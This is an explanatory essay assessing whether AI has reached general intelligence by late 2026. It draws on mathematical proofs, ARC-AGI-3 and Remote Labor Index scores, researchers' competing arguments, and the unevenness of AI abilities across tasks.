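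Also in November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude found one that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

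These results are better evidence than exam scores. A model can do well on an exam because its training data contained the answers, but nobody had the answers to these problems. Also, a proof checker verifies every step, so outsiders don't have to trust the company.

AI's results in mathematics don't show that it can solve any problem it is given. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. No mathematician could make progress on 372 open problems in a career. But people had chosen the problems, and deciding which questions are worth asking is part of a mathematician's job.

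### ARC-AGI-3

People get better at mathematics through years of study, which a model can replace with training. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's puzzles, instead tests how efficiently a system learns. Its 135 small games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

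| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The spring scores come from ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Mowshowitz's posts on the two newest models give their scores on the standard setup.

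In the standard setup, the software deletes the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the model's written notes. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the older parts when the record gets too long.

Astra's results suggest that this memory mattered more than how much reasoning the model did on each move. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

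The standard setup's score is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to pass the test in that setup. The adapted setup is closer to how people play, since they remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's best score depended on special software that rival developers cannot use. But Chollet told OpenAI in July that general settings available to all its customers were fair, unlike software built for the test or containing knowledge of it. ARC Prize says the adapted setup gives the model no hints about the games.

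The way a test is given can make a system look stupid. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes this danger alongside the more familiar one, that a system can look clever by taking shortcuts. The test setup was only part of the reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July, because Astra also did far better than Sol when both could keep their reasoning.

In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The baseline came from typical members of the public, not expert players, and the comparison counted only actions. A run of the test cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried. Still, Chollet's definition is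 about how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure Astra learned these games faster than most people do.

ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

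### Most cognitive work

Astra can learn a strange game faster than most people, and similar models can settle famous conjectures, but these systems often can't yet do ordinary office work.

The best test of this is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the freelancers'. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It also reported scores of about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra, the model that had prompted the claims of AGI two months earlier, and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

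The best AI system still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. The index is demanding because the agent has to deliver a finished product and gets no credit for doing most of it well. But it may also overstate AI's abilities, because freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, while many employees spend much of their time finding out what needs doing and persuading other people to do it.

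The way errors compound across steps helps explain both the low scores and their rapid rise. If a project has 20 steps and one bad step ruins it, an agent has to get each step right about 83% of the time to complete 2.5% of such projects, about 96% to complete 41%, and 99.5% to complete 90%. In real projects, an agent can go back and fix a mistake. But a modest gain in reliability can still produce a large gain in finished work, and an agent that is very good at each step can still fail at most projects.

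Other measures show that reliability is the weak point. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Astra could work alone for 12 hours if it only had to succeed half the time, but for 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. The 70-minute figure is second-hand and looks low, because METR had measured about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos at the same standard. The article also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. It lost $62,000 in its first four months, as the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question.

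OpenAI's own results are mixed as well. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task. On a test of automating multi-step office procedures, Astra scored only 41.4%.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that people "absolutely have not achieved AGI" (*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). He had asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This illustrates the need for supervision well, but it is weak evidence about Astra because he was using GPT-5.6.

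AI therefore does not yet outperform people at most cognitive work. That may change soon, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a language model trains on a single task, as a chess program does, but that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Once a model has these, he said, people can ask it to do almost anything. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes all other tasks possible.

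Someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language and reasoning are not as cleanly separated in a language model.

His argument about breadth is convincing, but it does not show that the models of 2023 were as good as people at any particular task. He treats the level of a system's intelligence as a separate question.

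*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* comment by four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued that machines were already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that this is obvious once people compare fairly and set aside their bias in favour of humans. They based their argument on behaviour, including the systems' success at the Turing test. People usually judge one another's intelligence the same way, since they cannot observe each other's minds directly.

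Marcus and two colleagues replied. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reason roughly like this:

1. A benchmark tests a limited skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train their models for it.
2. Different processes can produce the same behaviour.
3. A machine that matches people on a test may therefore work quite differently, and fail where people would not.
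4. So success on benchmarks, even on many of them, is not enough to establish general intelligence.

They illustrate the second step with pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody takes this as a sign that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Their evidence for the third step is a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers.

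This is a strong argument for testing machines in a wider range of situations. But performance still matters, because the study of news sources also found a difference in behaviour, which further training might remove. Some of the reply is already out of date. It plays down AI's success in mathematics on the grounds that the problems were often obscure and the models mostly recombined known techniques. The Navier–Stokes problem was not obscure, and human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques.

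### What AI may still lack

Joscha Bach, who objects to AI systems that have to read the whole internet, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. People fail this test by definition, so it is a standard for superintelligence. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute the milder complaint that models need far more text than a child does, because Astra learned the games quickly only after an enormous amount of training on other things.

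Current models also have difficulty retaining what they learn. When Astra played the ARC games, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were and what each control did. According to 虎嗅网, it discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. People usually get better at such games as they play more of them.

Brockman regards this as a technical detail. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that it could do so by writing notes to itself instead of changing its connection strengths. He said notes had worked far better than he would have expected two years earlier. He has a point about facts, such as a client's preferences, but it is less clear that notes can replace practice, since people who learn to drive or interview witnesses gain skills they could not fully write down.

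Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark. This is one person's impression of one model, and the mathematical results count against it as a judgement on AI in general, as does a result in computer science. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. Goertzel could still be right about other kinds of originality, such as inventing a new field or a new style of music, which are much harder to test.

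In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The tasks include following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments and mastering a new video game within hours. Three others are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

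Since only seven tasks remain without those three, an AI has to do work of prize-winning quality at least once to reach eight, which hardly any person could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Roytburg presents the list as a test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult, but Marcus and Brundage say they took it partly from an essay about matching "leading humans". An AI could be more capable than most people and still fail the test in 2027.

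### Physical skills

The coffee test, which people often credit to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Unlike the tasks that Marcus and Brundage are known for, it requires hands. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as one of many rival tests of AGI. The task is harder than it sounds because the machine has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, search the cupboards and handle whatever it finds there.

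The AGI Society found results for Astra only in skills that involve a computer, such as browsing, programming and professional work, and not a robot. Robots have made more progress on narrower jobs. Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare their crash rates with human drivers', and other teams have trained a single model on data from many kinds of robot. Neither amounts to a machine that can walk into any house and be useful there.

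Moravec would have counted making coffee as a cognitive ability, because most of the work of seeing and moving happens in the brain. Others might disagree, but if it counts, machines are still well short of surpassing people at everything, however well they do in mathematics.

### Uneven ability

People in the field call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can be superhuman at one task and fail at another that looks easier. Brockman, who uses the word, told an interviewer in the spring that AI was "absolutely superhuman at many tasks" but still struggled with some very basic ones. Astra's scores vary widely even among tasks that people do on a computer.

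| What the test measures | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Learning new games (ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup) | 99.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath, Tier 4) | 97.6% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% |
| Realistic office tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | 59.3% |
| Automating office procedures (AutomationBench) | 41.4% |
| Whole freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | about 21% |

The percentages are not comparable across tests, so 72.6% on one does not mean more ability than 59.3% on another. But the order of the scores is the reverse of what one would expect from a person, because anyone who could solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier could surely learn to automate an office procedure.

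Part of the explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, but nobody can automatically check whether a client will like a design or whether a shop should approve a request for leave. Longer tasks also give a system more chances to go wrong.

Human abilities tend to go together, so a single word like "clever" is useful for people. AI's abilities don't go together in the same way, so whether it has surpassed people depends on how one combines the scores. One could conclude that it has far surpassed them by looking at its best results, or that it isn't close by looking at its worst. Walsh told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but a company deciding whether to ask Astra or a lawyer to check a contract would learn very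 little from that.

The answer also depends on which people AI is compared with. Astra beat the median member of the public at ARC's games, the Remote Labor Index compares AI with professionals, and the Navier–Stokes proof solved a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to any comparison with individuals, because human intelligence is social and collective. A lone mathematician does depend on centuries of other people's work, but so does AI, and the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were also a collective.

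Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed testing AI on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and comparing it with people on each one separately (Fortune, 2026). Instead of a yes or no, this would produce a profile showing an employer or a government which abilities a particular system has and which it lacks. It would not settle whether Huang was right.
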